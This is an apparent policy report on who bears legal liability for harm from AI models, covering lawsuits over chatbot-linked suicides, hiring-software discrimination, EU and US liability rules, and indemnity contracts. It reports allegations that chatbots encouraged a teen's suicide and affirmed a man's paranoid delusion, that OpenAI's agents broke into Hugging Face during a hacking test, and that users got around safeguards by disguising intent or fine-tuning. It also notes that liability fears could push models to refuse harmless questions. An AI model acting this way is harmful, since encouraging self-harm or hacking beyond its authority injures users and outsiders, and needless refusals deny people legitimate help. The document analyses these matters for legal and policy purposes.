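Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. According to her complaint, the founders had developed the language model LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies. They left that November to start Character Technologies. Google supplied the company with cloud computing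 from 2023, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google argued that it could not be liable for an app it had neither made nor distributed. A judge of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected that argument at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and held that Google might be liable as the supplier of a component.

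Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. If true, this could mean that Google had taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. Showing only that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. The judge contrasted Garcia's allegations with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn, and the court had found that collaboration insufficient.

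Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help in committing it. To show knowledge, she pointed to Google employees' research into LaMDA's dangers. On substantial help, the judge distinguished Google from Twitter, which won a 2023 Supreme Court case over the Islamic State's use of its platform. Twitter had offered the group the same service as everyone else, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

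A developer that sells identical access to thousands of deployers looks more like Twitter on this point, so an aiding-and-abetting claim would usually be hard to make. A component claim might be easier than Garcia's, because she had to trace the app's model to work done at Google, while nobody would dispute that a tool running on Claude contains Anthropic's model. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective or that Anthropic had taken a substantial part in building the tool.

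The judge also let the product liability claims proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) quotes the judge's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. The defendants argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbots' words as speech, but the judge would not accept this so early in the case. Only a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress failed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the ruling and that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate."

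Ramakrishnan notes that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so the component theory survived a motion to dismiss in Garcia's case but never reached a jury. The settlement supports the fourth prediction, that losses return to the central firm through courts and regulators, only if Google paid part of it and could not recover that money from Character Technologies. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, which made recovery less likely. The case is also an imperfect guide to ordinary deployers, because few have founders who left the developer and later returned.

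### OpenAI's misuse defense

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger.

That November, OpenAI replied that Adam had misused ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's argument that its policies "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI also argued that Adam had disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. It added that it had tested the model thoroughly before release.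 Carrier Management (2025) reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

A breach of the usage policy helps a developer less in this kind of lawsuit than in a dispute with a deployer. Under an indemnity, the breach can be enough to make the deployer pay. In a tort case, it is only part of the evidence about who caused the death. It could even help the family, since OpenAI is unlikely to have banned the use of ChatGPT for suicide without foreseeing that some people would try it. The referrals are more useful to OpenAI because they suggest that it took some care. The family could answer that a system able to detect the danger 100 times should have done more than refer Adam elsewhere.

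The defense is weaker still when the victim never used the product. In December 2025 First County Bank sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son had killed her. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. OpenAI can blame the son, but it can't argue that his mother broke its terms. The teacher would be in the same position, since it was the swindler who wrote to her who broke the usage policy.

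The bank's complaint also alleges that Microsoft approved the release of the model, GPT-4o, through a joint safety board even though it knew that testing had been cut short. Because this allegation concerns Microsoft's part in releasing the model, it does not test whether a company that only resells a model would be liable.

Many similar suits have followed. Ramakrishnan lists seven that plaintiffs filed against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a suit alleging that Google's Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. These cases show that lawyers will pursue developers over deaths linked to their models, but all of them involve the developers' own chatbots, so they are weak evidence for the fourth prediction.

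### When a vendor acts for its customers

Employment law offers another way around the contract. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged discrimination by Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

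US discrimination law applies to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. If an employer lets a vendor's software reject applicants, the vendor is doing part of the employer's hiring and may be directly liable for discrimination, even though the employer chose the software. The 2024 ruling in Mobley v. Workday did not find that Workday had discriminated. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other older applicants to join Mobley's age-discrimination claim.

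The developer of a general-purpose model is one step further from the decision, because an employer may delegate its screening to Workday without delegating anything to the company whose model Workday uses. The agency argument would be stronger if deployers let a developer's own AI agents make the decisions, such as whether to reject a tenant or close a bank account.

Agency law could also make a developer liable for what its model does, as an employer is liable for a worker. Ramakrishnan considers this a poor fit. Suppose a user sends an AI agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. An employer is not normally liable for what a worker does outside the job, so the stranger might recover nothing from the user or the developer.

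In some cases the victim sues only the deployer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Because the customer had sued only Air Canada, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot's supplier was also at fault.

The clearest test would be a suit against both a developer and an unrelated deployer, followed by the developer's demand that the deployer reimburse it. Garcia's suit comes closest among these cases, but Google and Character Technologies shared too much history for it to be a good test. Mobley sued only the vendor, and Air Canada's customer sued only the airline.

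### A break-in with no deployer

Public officials can sue developers too. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents and models. One was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out that July during a test of their hacking abilities. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state's two main allegations are that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about its safety.

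This case shows a limit of developers' contracts. OpenAI was running its own agents, so there was no deployer to indemnify it and no customer whose misuse it could blame. Product liability would also be a poor fit, because it generally covers only products that have been sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law is better suited to harm from models a company uses internally and to harm that follows the theft of a model's weights.

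Government officials can also pursue developers over misuse by users. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images of women and children made with Grok. Although this was not a lawsuit, it is closer to the usual misuse problem, in which a developer supplies the tool and someone else chooses to do harm with it.

### Who should answer for misuse

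Supporters of developer liability argue that developers know the most about their models and, when they host them, can still change them after the sale. Strict liability, under which developers pay even if they were careful, would give them a reason to use that knowledge. Choi accepts this logic but points out that if developers don't know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, strict liability makes them pay without making anyone safer.

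The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law is too weak because some dangerous behavior emerges in ways nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large risk of such behavior can itself be negligent. This reply is persuasive if the developer knew the risk was large, but less so if it had no means of measuring the risk.

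Victims may also struggle to prove carelessness because many of the relevant experts work for developers, used to work for them or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes letting victims take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if they show that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

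In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that users and deployers should be held responsible. The article concerns a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when their customers break securities law, unless the providers took reasonable steps to prevent this. Solowey argues that a brokerage with its own compliance staff can prevent such violations more cheaply than the developer of a general-purpose model. Even an individual could probably get legal advice about one planned transaction for less than it would cost a developer to guard against every possible violation.

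That argument works well for specialized rules, which a deployer often has to know anyway, but less well for a weakness that thousands of deployers share and the developer could fix once. Solowey also warns that plaintiffs would pursue the developer because it has more money, even if a user was clearly responsible. The mortgage cases support this prediction, since investors pursued Bank of America over Countrywide's loans partly because the bank could pay.

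Ramakrishnan supports liability for careless developers but opposes a general rule of strict liability for misuse. If a novice used programming skills learned from a model to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet, strict liability would penalize the developer for making a good teacher. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would have a reason to make its model refuse harmless questions too. Negligence law avoids much of this problem because the developer pays only if providing the information was unreasonable, though a developer that fears mistaken verdicts may still be too cautious.

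In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball suggests relying more on contracts. AI systems would negotiate terms for each commercial use, so a florist might get generous protection from the developer and a hospital much less. The contracts could compensate outsiders in exchange for shielding the developer from tort claims. A reader objected that the hardest question is what happens to an injured person who has no contract with the developer. Ball's system could solve this problem only if the law required the contracts to include enough compensation, because neither the developer nor its customer has much reason to bargain for a stranger.

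### How liability can discourage safety research

A developer that investigates its model's dangers may create evidence against itself. If its researchers find that the model sometimes encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves, a victim's lawyer could use their report to argue that the model caused an injury and that the developer knew of the risk. That argument could lead to punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish the defendant. The developer could cite the same research as evidence that it was careful, but Ramakrishnan fears that companies will often prefer not to do the research.

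Mortgage sellers had a milder version of this problem. A seller's deadline to cure a defect or buy back the loan could start when the seller discovered the defect on its own, so checking old loans could force it to pay for defects that might otherwise never have cost it anything. Ignorance is more dangerous in AI because governments and the public depend heavily on developers to find out what their models can do.

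Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence that a model caused harm would become even more damaging to its developer. Strict liability could also encourage developers to release models for download, which is riskier than hosting them. A developer that hosts its model may have records linking it to a cyberattack, while the victims of an attack with a downloaded copy may never learn which model the attacker used. Negligence law gives developers at least one reason to choose the safer option of hosting, since a jury might find a downloadable release careless.

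Liability also loses much of its force when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programs:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss if it must always pay | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
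| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive program is by far the best for society. But under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic one. Moving to the advanced program would cost another $40 million but reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion.

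Negligence law can do better, because adopting the advanced program frees the developer from liability altogether if a court would treat that program as reasonable care. The developer then spends an extra $40 million to avoid the full $50 million expected loss it would face under the basic program. These figures do not support Ramakrishnan's suggestion that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive program. That program costs $190 million more than the basic one and would save the developer at most $50 million. If courts demanded it, the developer would do better financially to keep the basic program and risk bankruptcy.

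Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone cannot make developers careful enough about the largest risks, and that the law should require them to investigate those risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

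## Laws that limit what the contracts can shift

A legislature can make a company liable for harm regardless of its contracts. Georgia did this to mortgage buyers in 2002, but the original version of its law was in force for only five months.

### Georgia's attempt to reach loan buyers

Repurchase clauses determined who paid when a loan buyer lost money, but they gave no remedy to a borrower whom a broker had cheated. If a broker sold someone an expensive mortgage by falsely promising to refinance it on better terms within a year, the borrower could raise the fraud as a defense when the original lender tried to collect. Once a trust had bought the loan in good faith, the borrower usually had to pay anyway, because the holder-in-due-course rule protects innocent buyers of a debt from most complaints about how the seller made it. Engel and McCoy (2007) argue in *Turning a Blind Eye* that securitization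 left injured borrowers with little legal recourse, since it also financed small brokers and lenders that could not pay a judgment.

Assignee liability removes part of that protection by letting borrowers bring some claims against whoever now holds the loan. The loan buyer is then like an AI developer whom the retired teacher sues, because in both cases an outsider can make the central firm pay for what a weaker firm did.

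Federal law already imposed assignee liability on a small class of very expensive mortgages, and Georgia's law went further. Robinson (2002), in *Freddie Nixes Georgia High Cost Loans*, reported that Freddie Mac would change what it bought in the state from that November. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) announced it would stop rating bonds backed by loans the law covered. According to Inman News' *S&P to reject some Georgia loans* (2003), S&P had concluded that neither extra financial protection nor a different legal structure could shield investors from the liability. National Mortgage News reported that Moody's, another rating agency, objected to "potentially unlimited punitive damages."

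Dozens of mortgage lenders had announced they were leaving Georgia before S&P took a public role, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). After S&P's announcement, state legislators negotiated amendments with the agency and passed them in March 2003. The amendments protected loan buyers from class actions and limited what an individual borrower could collect from them, but buyers of high-cost loans remained liable for violations. S&P then resumed rating bonds with Georgia loans, on condition that it received representations and warranties that the loans complied with the amended law (National Mortgage News). Loan buyers went back to relying on sellers' promises, and many of those sellers failed four years later.

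S&P's objection had some basis. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 loans of $150,000 each, and ten of them break the law. If a buyer can owe no more than the amount of each loan, the pool can lose at most $1.5 million, or 1 percent of its value, and investors can set that aside. If punitive damages have no limit, a jury could award more than that over a single loan.

Engel and McCoy accept that liability needs a ceiling. They propose full but quantifiable liability, imposed only on trusts that lack adequate controls to filter out abusive loans. They also report that buyers concentrated their meaningful screening on loans from states with assignee liability and did little or none elsewhere. Although McCoy had been an expert witness for borrowers, this pattern is better evidence of deterrence than anything in the record of the repurchase clauses.

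AI developers could threaten to leave a state that passed a law like Georgia's. The threat would be less convincing in California or the European Union, because a developer that left would lose far more business than lenders lost in Georgia. Also, no company in AI has the power S&P once had to close a market to every seller at once.

### A capped version after the crash

Congress brought back a limited form of assignee liability in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Lenders must now make a reasonable, good-faith judgment, based on verified information, that a borrower can repay. If a lender doesn't and the loan later goes into foreclosure, the borrower can use the violation to reduce the debt, even if the lender has sold the loan.

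The act limits how much the holder can lose this way. The main penalty is up to three years' worth of the interest and fees the borrower has paid, plus actual damages and legal costs. On a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage at 6 percent, three years of interest is about $53,000. Lenders can largely avoid the risk by making "qualified mortgages," which meet standard limits on fees and risky features. S&P had wanted something similar from Georgia, namely a liability that a buyer could price and a safe category of loans.

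Dodd-Frank also requires firms that turn loans into bonds to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. Regulators exempted pools made up entirely of qualified mortgages, so the rule does not apply to much of the market. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to bear a fixed share of misuse losses, regardless of its indemnity terms. Five percent would probably be too little, because in the earlier example with 1,000 deployers, the developer had to bear more than a third of the losses before it had a financial reason to fix the model.

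### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) lists software and AI systems among the products covered, so European courts will not have to decide whether they count as products, a question American courts still face. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected from December 9 (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

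The directive also covers components, including digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A talking teddy bear that sends a child's questions to a hosted model depends on such a service. If a defect in the model makes the bear defective and a child is hurt, both the toy maker and the model's developer can be liable.

Suppose a court awards the child's family €2 million. The family can collect all of it from either company, and neither can limit this liability by contract. A disclaimer that the model comes "as is" would therefore not protect the developer from the family's claim. If the toy maker has gone bankrupt, the developer pays the full amount.

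The directive still allows the developer's indemnity. Its ban on limiting liability protects injured people, and companies can agree on which of them will bear the final cost. A company that has paid the victim can seek reimbursement under national law from others that are liable. Under a special rule for software, a manufacturer cannot recover from a very small or small company that supplied a defective software component if the manufacturer agreed by contract to give up that right. This rule fits the case of a large carmaker that buys code from a startup, but in AI the supplier is usually the larger company. The directive has no matching rule for larger suppliers, so whether a toy maker that had accepted a cap of 12 months' fees could recover more than that from the developer would depend on national contract law.

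Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defense if the defect came from software, an update or a missing security update that was still within its control. A developer that hosts its model can therefore be liable for a flaw it introduced months after the deployer signed up. A substantial modification or update after the start date may also bring an older product under the new rules (Jones Day, 2026), which could soon happen to any model whose developer keeps changing it.

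The directive would not help the retired teacher, because it does not cover savings lost to fraud. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That could protect some people who publish model weights, although a toy maker that built such a model into a bear would still be liable for defects in the bear.

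A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it was likely. Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter for AI behavior that no existing test would reveal. The directive lets countries remove the defense. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it.

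In August 2026, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having completed their national laws. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The delay matters because a victim generally cannot rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

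### When changing a model makes a company its provider

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with duties to regulators, not compensation. It places the heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring software.

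Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same happens if it gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A recruitment agency that used the letter-writing tool to rank applicants would become a provider even if it didn't change the software. A contract can assign the provider's duties differently only when the company has just put its own name on the system.

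The original provider must then give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. In Europe, a usage policy that forbids a high-risk use might therefore also free a company from the duty to help a customer that adopts that use anyway.

A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has much the same difficulty. It knows how the product will screen applicants and has the final responsibility for complying with the rules on high-risk systems, but much of the information stays with the model's developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), based on work with staff of a partner bank, found that the company may struggle to get the technical evidence it needs from the developer.

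A separate test applies to general-purpose models such as Claude. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies one becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. If that training took 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the software firm fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 5,000 letters of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six calculations for each parameter and token:

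6 × 10¹¹ × 2,500,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸

The firm would have to use about two million times as much computing power to reach the threshold. Yet researchers have removed a model's safeguards with very little fine-tuning, so computing power is a poor measure of danger. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks. They would also use the same test for both laws, so that a company that became a provider under the AI Act would become a manufacturer under the liability directive. This would be simpler for companies, but a small deployer that modified a model could then be liable to injured people as well as responsible to regulators.

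### American bills that pull in both directions

Congress has passed very little on the subject. In early August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent. Several bills and drafts would do more, and some states have acted on their own.

| Law or proposal | Status | Effect on developers |
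|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | In the Senate since September 2025 | Makes them liable for many harms, including financial loss |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (federal) | Introduced by October 2026 | Makes them liable for hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act (federal) | Draft, October 2026 | Makes it easier for outsiders to sue them |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years |
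| AB 316 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Removes one defense, for deployers too |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Still in committee in late March 2026 | Protects them from most claims over catastrophes |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed in July 2026 | Adds audits and fines, which only the state can enforce |

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would go furthest toward moving losses to developers. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about its product. It would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, including one that causes harm when someone misuses the product in a foreseeable way. The victim could sue without having a contract with the developer. Because the bill counts financial injury as harm, the retired teacher could sue Anthropic for her savings, but she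 would have to prove that Claude was defective or that Anthropic had been careless.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the model or substantially modified it. A change that the developer authorized or could reasonably have anticipated would not count as substantial. The developer would therefore usually remain responsible for models fine-tuned on its own service. This is consistent with the earlier argument that the developer can test modified models more cheaply.

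The bill would bar developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive rights, block access to a court or "unreasonably" limit liability for the harms it covers. That would threaten the arbitration clauses and perhaps the 12-month caps. The effect on the deployer's indemnity is less clear, because the bill does not mention a deployer's promise to reimburse a developer. A developer could argue that such a promise leaves its liability to victims intact, while a deployer could reply that a developer reimbursed in full has escaped liability in practice.

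The bill also contains something like the repurchase clause that AI contracts lack. A deployer that has to pay for harm the developer caused can demand reimbursement from the developer, including legal fees. When the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that has done nothing wrong itself. So the deployer mainly pays in the developer's place when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and then the right to reimbursement may be worth very little. Loan buyers had the same problem with bankrupt lenders.

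A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn contains similar rules, including the ban on unreasonable limits, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy covers both developers and operators of AI agents, and adds criminal liability. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

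California's AB 316 is much narrower. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a defense like the one Air Canada tried with its chatbot. A developer and a deployer can still blame each other, and the law does not affect indemnity agreements between them.

Illinois considered a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI backed the bill, which covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later called the company's blanket support an oversight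 and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

The bill would have shielded developers from claims of ordinary carelessness, which most victims would try to prove. A developer that published a protocol and then failed to take reasonable care would have owed victims nothing, leaving them to seek compensation from a deployer or the person who misused the model. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

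Illinois enacted SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so it gives victims no new claim for compensation.

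Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could protect developers more broadly. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would ban state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tort law comes mostly from state courts, so the teacher could still sue for negligence if the ban overrode only statutes about AI. If it also covered tort claims, she might have no way to sue the developer.

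Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write that draft, later proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help people sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have considered putting both ideas into one bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. This combination would help victims only if they could sue over a breach of the federal duty and that duty was at least as strict as the state rules it replaced.

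### Indemnities that courts will not enforce

Courts already refuse to enforce some indemnities. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), disability groups sued the apartment company Archstone because its buildings were not accessible enough. Archstone tried to use an indemnity in its contract to make its architect, Niles Bolton, cover the cost, but a federal appeals court refused to allow it. PLUS's *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), by two lawyers at the firm Dentons, quotes the court's view that the disability law was "regulatory rather than compensatory." An owner that can pass on the entire cost of a violation has less reason to check that the plans comply.

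A federal trial court applied the same reasoning to employment that year in *EEOC v. Blockbuster*. It held that Blockbuster could not use an indemnity to shift all of its responsibility for complying with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Suing for breach of contract instead does not avoid this limit, because courts have treated such a suit as an indemnity claim when the plaintiff seeks to recover the entire loss.

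If a housing company owes $1 million for discrimination and its architect was 40 percent responsible, some courts would let the company recover $400,000 from the architect, but not the full million. This partial recovery, called contribution, is harder to get in employment cases because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that Title VII gives employers no right to it. A company may also sue over a contractual promise that doesn't depend on discrimination law. In a 2023 New York case, a property owner could pursue its architect for failing to report defects because the contract required those reports.

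An employer that buys AI hiring software could therefore be unable to enforce its vendor's indemnity after a discrimination judgment. The rule could also work against vendors and developers. If a court holds that a company like Workday acted as the employer's agent and broke the law itself, that company may be unable to pass the whole judgment on to the employer. The Dentons lawyers advise customers to negotiate for regular testing, audit rights and information about training data. These promises may be easier to enforce than a broad indemnity, and they could help prevent discrimination.

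These decisions concern federal laws with a regulatory purpose. Courts usually enforce indemnities for ordinary negligence between businesses, but many require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. Texas is especially strict. Its "express negligence" rule requires the contract to state specifically and conspicuously that the indemnity covers the protected company's own negligence. The Texas Supreme Court has also applied the rule to defense costs.

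This could matter to SpaceXSI, which sends its disputes to Texas courts. Suppose victims of an impersonation scam sue SpaceXSI for negligence and win $5 million. If Texas law governs the contract and the indemnity does not expressly cover SpaceXSI's own negligence, the deployer would owe nothing toward the judgment. It would not have to pay SpaceXSI's lawyers either, even if SpaceXSI won. SpaceXSI could fix this by adding a prominent sentence that expressly covers its own negligence, but a customer's lawyer would be more likely to notice it and object.

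## Whether deployers can pay what they have promised

Clearer wording might make SpaceXSI's indemnity enforceable, but it would not give the deployer the money to pay. The earlier example of a $5 million claim assumed that the software firm could pay. If it can't pay in full, the developer recovers only part of its loss, and the firm has less reason to prevent the fraud.

### How limited assets weaken the promise

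Suppose a firm has assets A and a chance p of causing harm H in a given year. The expected harm is p times H. The firm can lose no more than it has, so its own expected cost is p times the smaller of A and H:

p × min(A, H)

Suppose the software firm is worth $1 million and has a 1 percent chance each year of facing the $5 million claim. Leaving legal fees aside, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the firm's expected cost is $10,000, because it can lose no more than it is worth. A safeguard that removes the risk for $20,000 a year would be well worth buying for society, but the firm refuses it because it would cost twice what the firm expects to save.

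A firm worth more than $2 million would buy the safeguard. Stricter contract terms would not lead the smaller firm to buy it, because that firm has already promised more than it owns. Even if the possible claim rose to $50 million, the smaller firm's expected cost would still be $10,000.

If the victims sue the developer and win, the developer pays them $5 million and recovers at most $1 million through the indemnity. Its expected cost is therefore at least $40,000 a year, and it would save money by paying for the whole safeguard itself. A discount of slightly more than $10,000 would also persuade the firm to install it. But if the victims sue only the firm, the victims bear the $4 million it cannot pay, and the developer has much less reason to help.

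The developer may recover far less than $1 million. Suppose the firm has $200,000 in cash and a business whose future profits are worth $800,000. The owners stand to lose both, which gives them some reason to be careful. But customers may leave once the fraud becomes public, and then only the $200,000 remains. Any bank with a secured loan to the firm would also collect before the developer.

### Many claims from one flaw

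Thousands of customers may use the same version of a model, so one faulty update can cause losses for all of them at once, as the policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* points out. It cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a security company's update disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. One estimate put the insured losses at up to $1.5 billion.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 deployers like the software firm. Each has $1 million and a 1 percent chance each year of a $5 million claim, and the victims always sue the developer. The claims might be unrelated, or they might all come from one flaw that has a 1 percent chance of appearing each year.

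| | Unrelated claims | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in a year | About 10 | Usually none, but 1,000 in one year out of 100 |
| Harm when claims arrive | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Most that deployers can repay | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Developer's remaining loss | $40 million | $4 billion |
| Developer's average loss per year | $40 million | $40 million |

The average loss is the same, but a developer can budget for unrelated claims. It would very rarely face more than 20 in a year, so its annual loss would seldom exceed $80 million. A $4 billion loss could bankrupt a smaller developer, which would have seen no sign of it in previous years' accounts.

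Clustering also reduces what each deployer can pay. A firm with $1 million in assets and profits of $400,000 a year could pay five claims of $400,000 if they arrived a year apart. If all five arrived together, it could pay only half of the $2 million it owed.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. A few organizations make the most advanced models, and a product built around one model's quirks may be costly to move to another. FoloToy switched its teddy bear to a different model within weeks, but a hospital or a bank would probably need much longer.

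Falling house prices had a similar effect on mortgage lenders. They caused defaults across the country, including on loans from lenders that had never dealt with each other. They also raised the cost of each default and reduced the value of the lenders' collateral. A model flaw may create more victims, but it does not increase each victim's loss or directly reduce the deployer's savings.

The comparison with mortgage lenders is even weaker for hosted models, because the developer may be able to fix the flaw within days, whereas no lender could restore house prices. A flaw also affects some deployers more than others. If a model becomes too willing to impersonate a bank, the flaw matters a great deal to a firm that sells a letter-writing tool but very little to one that sells invoice-checking software. Lawsuits also take years and move at different speeds, which gives some deployers time to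 earn the money they owe.

A court ruling might concentrate claims more than a technical fault would. If courts decided that developers owed a duty of care to people who lose money to fraud, as Ramakrishnan proposes, victims of several years of scams could sue at once. The memo describes the same danger for insurers when a change in privacy or copyright law makes past conduct grounds for new lawsuits.

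Clustered claims also give deployers their best argument for not paying. If 1,000 products fail in the same way, the likely cause is the model they share. Deployers whose contracts have exclusions for the developer's own wrongdoing would then rely on them.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

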